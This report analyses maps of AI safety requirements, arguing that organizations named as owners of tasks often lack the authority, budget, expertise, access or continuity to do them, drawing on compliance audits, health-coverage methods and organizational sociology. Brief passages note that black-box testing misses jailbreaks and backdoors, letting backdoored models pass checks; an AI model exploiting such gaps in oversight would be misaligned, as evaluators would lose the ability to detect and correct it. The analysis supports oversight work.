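# Nominal Ownership and Real Capacity in Maps of AI Safety Requirements

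## Requirement maps and how a claimed task comes to be counted as covered

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended. Companies, government institutes, regulators, universities and charities all do parts of this work, and nobody directs the whole. People who want to know what is missing therefore draw up requirement maps. A requirement map lists the things that must be done for advanced AI to go safely and names the body responsible for each. For example, it might name a government testing institute beside the entry "someone outside the company tests each frontier model before release". A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time.

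A requirement map lists what must go right and who does each thing, mainly to show which requirements have no name listed beside them. A charity can use those gaps to decide what to fund next, and an engineer can use them to choose where to work. *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models has anyone done this*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether anyone has matched safety organizations with the ways AI could fail, since the result could "inform funding and research priorities". Fathom's *Peaks and Valleys*, an analysis of gaps in American AI governance, is likewise meant to direct attention and resources to the gaps it finds.

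A nominal owner is a body that claims a task or has been assigned it, whether or not it can do the task. Nominal coverage is the share of requirements that have such an owner. The people compiling a map can reach 100% nominal coverage without learning whether any owner has the staff, money or powers for its job, so high coverage may be less reassuring than it looks.

### A map of six rows

The map below is an illustration, with invented owners and invented answers in the last column. An ordinary requirement map would not have that column.

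| What must happen | Named owner | Can the owner do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the company tests each frontier model before release | A government testing institute | No. Companies may refuse to hand over a model |
| The company protects its models from theft | The company's security team | Yes |
| Someone stops a release when tests turn up a serious danger | The company's safety committee | No. The committee advises and the chief executive decides |
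| Companies report serious accidents to a public body | A state reporting office | Yes |
| Someone watches what AI agents do inside the company | An internal monitoring team | No. Two engineers watch thousands of agents |
| Rival governments warn each other of a dangerous accident | Nobody | No owner |

Five of the six rows have a named owner, so nominal coverage is 83%. Only two rows, or 33%, have an owner that can do the task. A funder who sees just the first two columns finds one gap, warnings between governments, and puts all of this year's money there. The gap is real and the money may do some good, but outside testing, the power to stop a release and the monitoring of agents are in roughly the same state and get nothing.

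### From a claim to a covered row

The funder's reasoning, written out, goes like this:

1. A body claims the task, or someone has assigned the task to it.
2. Bodies mostly do what they claim.
3. So the task is covered.

Anyone can confirm from a website or a statute that a body claims a task. The mistake is to assume that bodies mostly do what they claim. That assumption is reasonable for a town's fire brigade, which can be listed as covering fires without an audit because fires are frequent, everyone can see whether the engines come, and the town has paid for them for a century. Many AI safety tasks have no such record. The task may be two years old, and its failure may stay invisible until something goes badly wrong.

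One direct test of the assumption used eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as adversarial testing and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Fifteen AI companies signed them in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on whether its own publications show that it met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it.

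The 53% figure measures how much of the promised work a diligent outsider could confirm from the companies' own accounts, not how often companies keep their promises. It could understate compliance, because a zero means that the search did not find sufficient public evidence, and a company has decent reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Some signatories barely develop models, so the commitment on weights fits them poorly. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024. The figure could overstate compliance too, because Wang and colleagues deliberately left out press reports and outside analysis, so a company could earn a point on its own word. Someone compiling a requirement map is also an outsider, usually with far less time for each row.

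The variation between companies matters as much as the average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. So how much a claim counts as evidence depends on which body makes it and which task it covers. A map that lists every claimant in the same way loses that information.

### Why public documents conceal the failure

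A compiler works mostly from public documents, which are much better at showing which body has a task than what resources that body has to do it. This is because a mandate, the formal assignment of a task to a body, usually originates in a document, such as a government plan or a law, whose text makes the assignment. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, for example, gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Department of Commerce, the lead in research on frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", in publishing evaluations of them. A compiler can copy that line into an owner column, but has to look elsewhere to find out how many people the center can spare for the job.

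Budgets are published, but in other papers and under other headings. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership* (2025) covers American agencies' chief AI officers' credentials, compliance plans and budget requests in separate sections, and the budget analysis needed its own method. Few compilers will do that much research for one row among fifty. Missing powers are even harder to find, because institutes don't announce that companies may ignore them.

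Companies' publications have a similar defect. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a standard list of 24 AI risks. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. A reader can thus learn that a company has an AI governance program without learning which row of a map the program belongs in. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. Saeri and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot distinguish a company that manages its risks well but doesn't report it from a company that does not manage them. A company may also acknowledge a risk only for show. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares, so the percentages do not describe two of the developers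 that matter most to a requirement map, though what they disclose or omit is ambiguous in the same way.

### False coverage and false gaps

A compiler who relies on such documents can make two kinds of error. The first is false coverage, where the map marks a task as covered because someone has publicly claimed it, but nobody is doing it. A safety committee with an impressive web page but no power over releases produces false coverage. The second is a false gap, where people are doing a task well but the map marks it as a gap, typically because they have published nothing. A security team that tells nobody how it protects model weights may well produce a false gap.

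A false gap may lead a founder to spend months setting up an organization that already exists under another name, or leave two teams competing for the same few specialists. But people tend to discover the mistake, because a blank cell draws them to the task. The founder asks around, or a funder sends the proposal to someone who knows the area, and they soon learn that another team is already doing the work. The compiler then fills in the cell.

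When a row is wrongly marked as covered, nobody has a reason to make those calls. The funder skips the row, the newcomer hears that the institute is handling it and picks another subject, and the compiler spends the next update on the blank rows instead of rechecking this one. Wang and colleagues describe this effect in voluntary commitments, where a company's public pledge "can give the illusion that the company is taking significant action" when it has changed nothing.

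It is also socially harder to turn a covered row back into a gap than to fill a blank. A compiler can fill a blank by adding a name, and the new owner is usually pleased. Reopening the gap means stating in public that a particular body cannot do its job, probably without the internal facts to prove it. Corrections do happen when an insider talks, an auditor gets access, or the task fails visibly. But visible failure is a poor way to discover a gap when the task is stopping the release of a dangerous model, because the model will already have been released.

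Distrusting every name would still not be sensible. A map that marked every row as a gap would not help anyone with a limited budget decide where to spend it, and in the six-row example it would be wrong about the security team and the reporting office. The owner column is useful because it gives a compiler a list of bodies to ask about.

### What published maps record about owners

No published map found for this report records whether each owner has the capacity for its task. Most list either organizations or requirements and rarely link the two, so they have no column showing who owns each requirement.

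Some maps cover organizations. The *Map of AI Safety v2* sorts organizations, programs and projects into 16 categories. In *AI Watch*, a directory of people and organizations last updated in June 2024, Rice is unusually frank that an entry means an organization "claims to be working on AI safety or alignment", and does not judge whether it makes AI any safer. Other maps cover requirements. The *AI Resilience Project Database* merges many proposals for what people should build before advanced AI arrives. It lists each project's category, stage, summary and sources, but no owner. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* gives an overview of the efforts and how they connect, in the hope that readers will use it to find "bottlenecks or missing pieces", but does not attempt that step itself.

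The forum post on threat models suggests combining an existing catalogue of AI risks with an existing list of organizations. The result would be a requirement map that matches organizations to requirements. Rice's caveat would apply to every name on it, because if the list of organizations is a list of claims, the map's owner column is too.

Some published work records more than names. Arb Research's yearly review of technical AI safety lists people and funders for many lines of research and sometimes estimates how many people work on them. It puts one large area of model training at more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense". Headcount and funding are parts of capacity, so the review offers more than most maps. However, its entries are research programs, and the number of people studying a problem does not show whether any of them can make a company act on the findings. The reviewers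 spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and left out security and most policy work, where questions of power arise most often.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how responsible each of seven types of actor is for addressing each of 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies were rated highest, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 on most risks. These ratings can't fill the missing column for capacity, because the survey defined responsibility to include capability, obligation and causal influence, and did not separate who could act from who should. A 5 for governments might mean that they are able to deal with a risk, or that they have a duty to but can't. The ratings also cover types of actor, so they don't show whether any particular organization has the staff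 to do the work. When Saeri and colleagues compared the ratings with what large companies publish, the companies with the most responsibility for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

Government policy trackers come closest to requirement maps, since they list required actions and name an agency for each. The AI Action Plan tracker at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, records who is responsible, who supports them and what type of action the plan calls for, but none of these fields covers money or powers. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) follows the plan's 103 recommendations up to August 27, 2026, and describes agencies responding with requests for information, model evaluations, new standards and grant opportunities. A request for information shows that an agency has started work but is weak evidence that it can finish.

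An older tracker from HAI and RegLab, two Stanford research groups, has the most useful columns of any of these. Beside the responsible agency and the deadline, it lists each requirement's status according to the White House, according to the responsible body, and as far as outsiders can verify it. This separates claims from checks, which an ordinary owner column does not do. The tracker works best for tasks that end, such as publishing a report by a set date, because an outsider can look for the report. It works less well for ongoing tasks, such as testing each frontier model before release, because an agency that tested the last model may lack the staff, or the developer's consent, to test the next one.

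## What an owner needs in order to do the task

A requirement map with a column for capacity would have to record each owner's authority, budget, expertise, access and continuity. Together these make up real capacity, and having a mandate does not provide any of them.

Older fields have written some of this into law. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* obliges each member state to give its nuclear regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources", and to separate it from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, similarly requires member states to provide the national authorities that enforce it with adequate money, staff and infrastructure, including enough permanently available people with an in-depth understanding of AI. Such clauses make good checklists, but they are weak evidence that any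 particular regulator has the resources, because a government can fail to provide the funding it agreed to.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists six requirements for outside scrutiny of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Authority isn't listed separately, presumably because the paper is about outsiders who supply information that other people act on. Many owners on a requirement map have to act on information as well as supply it.

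### The five components

Authority is the power to make others comply. It always concerns a particular party and a particular act, so an agency may be able to demand a company's documents but have no power over its release dates. A team that only has to publish an account of what a model can do needs much less authority than a nuclear regulator, whose powers must extend to suspending or revoking a license.

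Budget covers money and computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that auditors need computing power to verify and rerun tests as well as to run them the first time. Anderljung and colleagues add that pay has to be high enough to attract leading experts, and suggest that developers could supply computing power as free credits. The credits would end the shortage of computing power, but the developer could withdraw them at any time.

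Expertise is the ability to design the work, carry it out and understand the result. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a handful of well-resourced organizations can run rigorous outside evaluations. The expertise to judge the risk from biological weapons is scarcer still, and perhaps only a few government bodies have it. An owner can borrow specialists, as Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do through subcontracts, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. But the owner still needs its own staff to choose the right specialists and notice when their work doesn't answer the question.

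Access is the ability to see what the task requires. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. A tester with "black-box" access to the model can send it questions and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on chosen data. "White-box" access lets the tester see and use everything, including the model's internal activity as it computes an answer.

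The differences affect what a tester can find out. A tester with black-box access who wants to know how often a model does something rare has to query it many times and count. With the probabilities, the tester can estimate the rate more directly. Further training can show whether a model that refuses a task has an ability that a determined user could bring out. A tester who sees the developer's own results can also look for what the developer missed. OpenAI once gave the evaluation organization METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones.

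Records of access can easily omit how long the owner has to use it. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before a frontier model's release. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. In one to three weeks, testers can often find only the obvious problems because they usually lack time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

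An owner that has to check a company's conduct, rather than one of its models, needs incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

Continuity means that the other four components last. It requires stable leadership and funding that the people being checked do not control. Continuity matters because most of these tasks repeat. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so an owner that did excellent work may have nothing useful to contribute a few months later.

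Independent funding belongs under continuity because an owner funded by the developer may lose its capacity once it finds something unwelcome. A rule that payment must not depend on the result helps, but the auditor may still expect the next contract to depend on it. Other industries commonly treat a firm as too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist auditor would find it hard to stay below that because there are so few frontier developers. Independence can also conflict with expertise, since many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar people who hold such shares directly from leading an audit, but let them take part in other roles if they disclose the shares. This seems a reasonable compromise while there are so few experts.

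Each component leaves signs that an outsider can look for, though some take persistence to find.

| Component | A sign that the owner has it | A sign that the owner lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | It has delayed a release against the developer's wishes | It makes recommendations and somebody else decides |
| Budget | It can repeat a failed test without asking the developer for computing credits | It skips planned tests when the credits run out |
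| Expertise | Its staff have found an error in a developer's evaluation | Its reports repeat the developer's figures without comment |
| Access | It receives the model and internal test results weeks before release | It starts testing on the same day as the public |
| Continuity | It kept its director and its funding after publishing an unwelcome finding | The company it checks can end its funding at will |

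### Two owners with opposite shortages

Suppose an AI company employs ten excellent researchers to make sure that it never releases a dangerous model. They have all the computing power they want, the newest model, every internal report, and secure funding for five years, but they cannot delay a release. They discover that a new model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and they report this clearly to the chief executive. The chief executive acknowledges their report but releases the model three days later, because a competitor plans to release one the day after that.

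Ten more researchers would have improved the memo, but the task was to prevent a dangerous release, and nobody on the team had the means to do that. If the task had been to find out whether the model was dangerous, the same ten people would have done it completely. Capacity therefore depends on the task, and a team can be fully capable of one row of a map and nearly helpless on the next.

Suppose a regulator has a generous budget, can ban any model, and can make companies send it whatever it requests, but employs nobody who can interpret an evaluation. When 200 pages of test results arrive, its officials will probably read the company's two-page summary and do what it suggests, so the company would in effect regulate itself. The officials could instead ban every model as a precaution. That would stop the dangerous models, but the regulator's task was to tell dangerous models from safe ones,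 and few governments would tolerate a total ban for long.

In each case, a shortage of one part of real capacity, the limiting component, stops the work even if everything else is plentiful. The researchers lack authority and the regulator lacks expertise, so they need different remedies. A few good hires might transform the regulator but would do almost nothing for the researchers.

### Why the weakest component sets the limit

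Anyone comparing fifty owners will want one number for each. For example, a testing body might score 0.1 for authority, 0.8 for budget, 0.9 for expertise and 0.7 for access, where 0 means it has none of what the task requires and 1 means it has all of it. The calculation can omit continuity, which concerns how long the other four last. The body looks moderately capable if its scores are averaged (2.5 divided by 4, or 0.625), but close to useless if the minimum, 0.1, is used instead.

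If the task needs every component, the minimum score is a better guide than the average. Suppose each score is the share of releases for which that component is good enough. Authority is good enough for only one release in ten, so the body can do the whole task for at most 10% of releases, far below the average score of 62.5%. The share could be zero, because access is inadequate for three releases in ten, and those three could include the one for which the body has enough authority. If the four shortages occur independently, the expected share is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 5%.

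The two rules also lead to different spending. Under the average, an extra 0.1 on any component adds 0.025 to the score, so a funder may as well buy whichever is easiest. Raising expertise from 0.9 to 1 lifts the average to 0.65 but leaves the minimum at 0.1, while raising authority from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts the minimum to 0.5. Further gains in authority raise the minimum until authority reaches 0.7, the same level as access. Beyond that, the minimum rises only if access improves too.

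Anderljung and colleagues write that whoever controls access "holds de-facto veto power over any scrutinizing activity". An owner with no access scores zero under the minimum rule, but could score 0.75 under the average with full marks for everything else.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is a compromise. It gives 0.47 here and falls to zero if any component is zero. The World Health Organization's *UHC index of service coverage*, which measures progress toward universal health coverage, combines 14 indicators in this way. The method suits an index made up largely of separate services, because vaccination protects children even where the treatment of heart disease is poor. It suits capacity less well because the components depend on one another, and a tester's staff, however excellent, can't protect anyone from a model they never see.

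Such scores are guesses, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 means little. The minimum rule is useful in practice because it makes a compiler look for the worst component first.

### When one component can replace another

A serious objection to the minimum rule is that organizations often make up for what they lack. Developers may follow advice that has no legal force because they trust the people who give it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has gained influence in roughly this way. A body can also use money to hire experts, or legal powers to demand access. On this view, an owner with a superb reputation could still rate well despite a low score for authority.

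The objection holds when the substitute still works in the cases for which the owner exists. Trusted advice works well when following it takes little sacrifice. A developer that hears of a flaw in its safeguards may be glad to spend a week repairing it, since the flaw would have embarrassed the company anyway. The same developer may be much less willing to postpone a major launch for three months, and its record of following easier advice is weak evidence that it would. Trust may therefore be all the authority an owner needs to improve safeguards. But if the owner's task is to stop a dangerous release, trust has to survive a conflict with the company's interests, and nobody knows whether it will until such a conflict happens.

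Money can buy expertise when there are qualified people to hire and time to hire them. When only a handful of organizations can do the work, a larger grant may just move the same specialists from one employer to another. Skill can partly make up for poor access, since a skilled tester learns more from the same hundred questions than an unskilled one, but it is unlikely to make up for it entirely. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off).

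Brundage and colleagues propose a substitute for access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference and count the refusal against the company, as auditors already do in finance. This works only if someone who matters to the company, such as an insurer or a large customer, will act on a bad audit. Otherwise the auditor has no authority to back up the audit.

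Some of what an owner needs cannot yet be bought at any price. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels technically and organizationally infeasible for now.

The minimum rule can accommodate the objection if compilers score what an owner can get done rather than its legal form. Suppose the testing body with authority of 0.1 on paper could persuade developers to delay six out of ten dangerous releases. Its authority for that task is then 0.6, and so is its minimum. This makes scoring harder, because the compiler has to estimate how a company would behave under pressure that may not have arisen yet, but it avoids dismissing every owner that lacks statutory powers.

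### Counting the cases an owner reaches

Scores describe what an owner could do, but measuring how often it does so requires counting cases, as public health researchers have done for nearly fifty years. Tanahashi (1978), in *Health service coverage and its evaluation*, treated coverage as depending on the whole process, from allocating resources to achieving the desired result. Each key stage has a condition that must hold before the service can help anyone. Tanahashi defined a coverage ratio for each stage so that a manager could see where the service was losing people and look for the bottleneck there.

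*Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar*, a later study, summarizes the model as five stages: the people for whom a service is available, those who can use it, those who are willing to use it, those who do use it, and those who receive effective care. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people need treatment for high blood pressure. The clinics have staff and drugs for 900 of them, 700 can get to a clinic, 600 are willing to go, 450 go, and 200 receive treatment that works. A health minister could truthfully announce coverage of 90%, based on staff and drugs, or 20%, based on effective treatment.

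Real health services lose many people between the early stages and the last. *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition* (Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of care for mothers and children that compared crude coverage with coverage adjusted for quality, and found average gaps of 10 to 38 percentage points, depending on the type of care. *Effective coverage for maternal health*, which covers seven low- and middle-income countries, generally found a substantial drop after accounting for whether the clinics women visited were equipped to help, and a further drop after accounting for the quality of care. In *Linking Household and Service Provisioning Assessments*, effective coverage was 36.4% for a broad set of services, but 78.7% for immunization and 10.1% for care after childbirth.

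These figures can't predict the size of the gap in AI safety. Amouzou and colleagues stress that studies define and measure quality so differently that even the health figures are hard to compare. But the figures do show that a service can reach people without helping them, even in health care, where people have far more practice measuring their work than in AI safety. The difference between the figures for immunization and for care after childbirth is also a reason not to apply one discount to every row of a map.

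Tanahashi's stages adapt fairly easily to model testing if we count releases instead of patients. The table follows ten invented releases through one testing body. The developer decides whether to hand over a model, so the ability to test it and the developer's willingness to cooperate become a single stage.

| Stage | Releases that reach it | Share of the ten | What mostly decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
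| The release falls within the mandate | 9 | 90% | The wording of the mandate |
| Testers can get the model before release | 6 | 60% | Access, and the authority to obtain it |
| Testers examine it in depth | 4 | 40% | Budget, expertise and time |
| The finding could change the decision | 1 | 10% | Authority over the release |

Nominal coverage is 90%, but effective coverage, the share of cases in which the task is done well enough to change the outcome, is 10%. The last row has the word "could" because a test that finds nothing alarming still counts, but only if an alarming result would have delayed the release or changed its terms.

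Health researchers often write effective coverage as a formula. *Effective coverage as a new approach to health system performance assessment* gives it as U/N × Q, where N is the number of people who need a service, U is the number who use it, and Q is the quality of what they get, as a share of the greatest possible benefit. For the ten releases, N is 10, U is 4, for the four in-depth tests, and Q is one quarter, because only one of those tests could affect anything. The result is again 10%.

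The stages also show where help would increase coverage most. Nine of ten releases pass the first stage, six of those nine pass the second, four of those six pass the third, and one of those four passes the last. If the testing body gained the power to act on all its in-depth tests, effective coverage would rise from 10% to 40%. If it instead got early access to all nine models in its mandate, coverage would rise to 15%, assuming that the later stages kept their present rates and its staff could test 50% more models. Extending the mandate to the tenth release would add about one percentage point. Yet an ordinary requirement map would show only this last gap, because the tenth release is the only one without a named owner.

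Amouzou and colleagues warn that the stages in the count have to be nested, meaning that every case at one stage must come from the stage before. A testing body might examine a model outside its mandate because a friendly developer invited it, or examine a model after release using the public version. If a compiler takes each total from a different list, a later stage can therefore come out larger than an earlier one. The compiler can avoid this by following each release by name through the stages.

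The other caution is that releases aren't equally dangerous. The 10% figure understates the protection if the one release that testers could influence was the year's most capable model, and overstates it if that release was a minor update. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access and minimal information might be suitable for a minor update, so not every release needs testing in depth. A careful compiler would count only the releases that do, just as health researchers count only the people who need a treatment.

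### Owners that cannot act and owners that do not

An owner may be entirely sincere about a task and still lack the capacity to do it. The ten researchers wanted to stop the release, worked hard and told the truth, and calling their team a nominal owner does not accuse them of anything. A low figure for effective coverage does not show why an owner fails.

A neglectful owner, by contrast, has what the task requires but doesn't use it. The opposite of neglect is what Anderljung and colleagues call a searching attitude, a readiness to look for unknown dangers rather than stop after the standard tests. A well-funded team with full access can lack that attitude, and more funding will not create it.

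To deceive, an owner must know the truth and conceal it. In an example from the same paper, tobacco companies had ample expertise and access, and had data showing that their products were harmful, but hid the evidence for about fifty years.

A capable owner can also decide not to act. Suppose the regulator hires good evaluators, who read the 200 pages and explain the danger correctly, but the head of the agency allows the release because she thinks the medical benefits outweigh the risk. She may be wrong, perhaps disastrously, but the agency has done its task. More evaluators would document her decision better without changing it, so people who disagree should dispute her judgment or try to change the law she applies.

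One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine supplying the missing component and ask what would change. If the ten researchers were given a veto and used it on Thursday morning, the problem was lack of authority, but if they never used it, something else was wrong. A real failure can have several causes. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the failure of the auditors at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after years of fraud, partly to formulaic standards and an oversight committee short of expertise and resources. They also blame the auditors' lack of independence and their incentives not to criticize the company. Giving the committee more expertise and resources would not have removed those incentives.

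These cases often look the same from outside. A safety body that has not delayed a release in three years may have no power to do so, may not be looking, may be hiding what it found, or may have examined each model properly and been right to let it through. An owner can also move from one category to another. An institute may accept a testing task in good faith in January and learn by June that no developer will give it a model early. If its director still writes in the annual report that the institute tests frontier models before release, the institute has moved from lacking capacity to something close to deceit.

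## Why organizations take on tasks they cannot carry out

An institute may have good reasons to agree to test frontier models before any developer has agreed to supply them. Accepting the task may bring it a seat at international meetings and a claim on next year's budget, neither of which it would get by declining. Sociologists have studied this kind of incentive since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and charities.

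### Why structure brings support

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations have so much formal structure when it seemed to coordinate so little of their work. Researchers kept finding organizations in which staff broke the rules, nobody carried out the decisions, and the work got done some other way. These findings conflicted with the usual theory that organizations create departments, rules and job titles because complicated work needs coordinating.

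Their answer was legitimacy, meaning that other people accept an organization as proper and worth supporting. Courts, insurers, investors and governments share beliefs about what a responsible organization should have, and one without those things looks negligent. A company therefore needs a safety department and No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces the signs. Econometric forecasts reassure investors even if "no one may read, understand, or believe them", and if a plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts to show they were prudent.

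Such structures often fit the work badly, and close inspection would reveal this. Organizations therefore tend to separate their formal structure from what they do in practice, which is called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and avoid collecting figures on results. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. Outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies mostly accept an organization's credentials at face value, because an inspection implies that somebody may be incompetent or acting in bad faith.

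People also say that "the engineers" will solve a problem without knowing who the engineers will be or exactly what they will do. Most entries in the owner column of a requirement map are statements like that.

The theory predicts more decoupling where results are harder to judge. Customers and governments can inspect each car, which limits how far a carmaker can rely on appearances. They can't inspect a school's graduates in the same way, and many AI safety tasks are even harder to judge, because success means that an accident didn't happen. However, Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test and didn't estimate how common decoupling is, so their theory is a good reason to check whether an owner can do its task, but not enough to assume that it can't.

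### Two kinds of decoupling

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy has little connection to the organization's goals.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, which reportedly never received that much. This is an AI example of policy–practice decoupling. Means–ends decoupling could occur at a company that promises to have outsiders check every new model for backdoors. The company could hire good testers, give them black-box access before each release, and publish their reports on time. But Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, so the company could keep its promise for years while models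 with backdoors passed every check.

A requirement map is more likely to miss means–ends decoupling than a policy that nobody carries out. A map with only an owner column will miss both. Once the compiler starts checking, though, a policy that nobody carries out tends to leave something missing, such as a test report. The company in the backdoor example has the staff, the budget and the reports, so to find the fault, the compiler has to know enough about testing to ask whether this kind of test can detect this kind of danger.

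Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, studied how both kinds arise among charities. They interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofit organizations around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Often a funder had required the plan, and sometimes a board member or consultant had suggested it. Some leaders had become fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. The researchers attribute unimplemented policies to a "lack of will or capacity", and a list of charities with strategic plans would not show whether a charity had either. The study covers one region and relies mainly on what leaders said about their own organizations, so it is better evidence that this variety exists than of its extent.

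Means–ends decoupling also does harm beyond wasting effort. Bromley and Powell argue that organizations that try to monitor work with an unclear link to results develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their main goals. A safety team in this position might spend more time documenting its tests, leaving less time to find out whether they work.

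### Copying the form of institutions that work

Governments in poor countries often stay weak through decades of aid and reform. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) attributes this partly to isomorphic mimicry, in which an organization copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function.

Several cases come from *Looking Like a State* (2012), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. After violence in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission provided a modern courthouse and jail. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique reformed its public finances so thoroughly that a standard assessment put it ahead of every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. In that assessment, its formal changes averaged a B and its actual practice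 a C.

India's schools are the most worrying case, because the reform there came with substantial funding. In the 1990s, a survey of rural areas in selected states found that 48% of teachers were absent. The government then expanded budgets, hired and trained teachers, and improved the buildings. Surveyors returned in 2008 and found higher enrollment and many better buildings, but their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48%. Many people judged the program by its inputs and called it a success.

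An organization can earn legitimacy by showing results or by resembling organizations that people already respect. Resemblance is usually easier, and it is enough when nobody measures results and no competitor can take over the work. Public bodies are often in this position, since a country has only one police force and one air pollution regulator. Funders can strengthen the incentive to imitate by rewarding what they can see within a year, such as a new law or a training course.

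*Building State Capability* also describes how people come to define a problem as the lack of a particular solution. For example, a government has half-finished roads because its budgets swing from year to year. Advisers think a medium-term spending plan would help, and before long they describe the problem as the lack of such a plan. Adopting one then solves the problem by definition, even if the roads remain half-finished. A blank cell in a requirement map's owner column has the same effect. The compiler wanted somebody to test models, but the blank cell makes the problem look like the lack of a testing body, which a government can fix by announcing one.

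Copying isn't always a mistake. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock accept that a good vaccine should go to everyone, but they object to copying institutions that depend on many people's daily judgment. They also point out that well-governed countries organize schools and banks very differently, so whether an institution's form is familiar is weak evidence of how well it works. Several governments have opened AI safety institutes since Britain did so in 2023, and an outsider can learn almost nothing from their similar names about which of them can get access to an unreleased model.

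### Giving weak bodies heavy tasks too early

Overloading a weak organization can destroy some of the capacity it had. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call this premature load bearing. Pritchett and de Weijer (2010) compare it to an athlete putting weight on an injury too soon and making it worse.

Afghanistan set up a department to survey land in 1963. By 1977 surveyors had covered around 45% of landowners, at enormous cost, but the department had issued no title deeds. A later national strategy promised that registration would start in all urban and rural areas by the end of 2008. In 2006 the Afghan government had about $105 per citizen to spend, including aid, roughly a fifth of what American government had per citizen in 1902 after adjusting for prices. The Afghan government was supposed to run schools, courts, taxation and much else on the same money.

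The best numerical evidence comes from building permits. Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, compares how long a permit should take under each country's law with how long firms say it took. In Sudan the law implied 270 days, but 101 of the 108 firms surveyed got their permit in under 15 days, and the median was five days. Most of these firms had presumably made a deal with an official. In countries with very weak administrations, stricter rules went with more quick permits, by 10 percentage points in one version of the analysis, whereas they would mean fewer if firms and officials followed the law.

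Pritchett suggests that an unrealistic rule puts officials under unbearable pressure not to enforce it, and that ignoring it soon becomes normal. Hardly anyone then has a reason to fix the rule. Firms find a private deal easier than lobbying, and the people who campaigned for the strict law don't want it relaxed. The data show an association across countries, so other explanations remain possible, such as corrupt officials writing strict rules to sell exemptions.

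An AI testing body could suffer the same damage. If five people must approve every frontier model within two weeks, they will probably skip the slow tests at first and eventually sign whatever the developer sends. Staff who joined a year later would learn that approval requires only a signature. A larger budget would then help less than it would have at the start, because the body would also have to break a habit that developers had come to rely on.

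### NASA's safety organization

NASA had people responsible for safety throughout the space shuttle program, but it still lost two shuttles and fourteen astronauts. The two official investigations were seventeen years apart, so comparing them shows what happened to a weak owner of safety after a national inquiry exposed its weakness.

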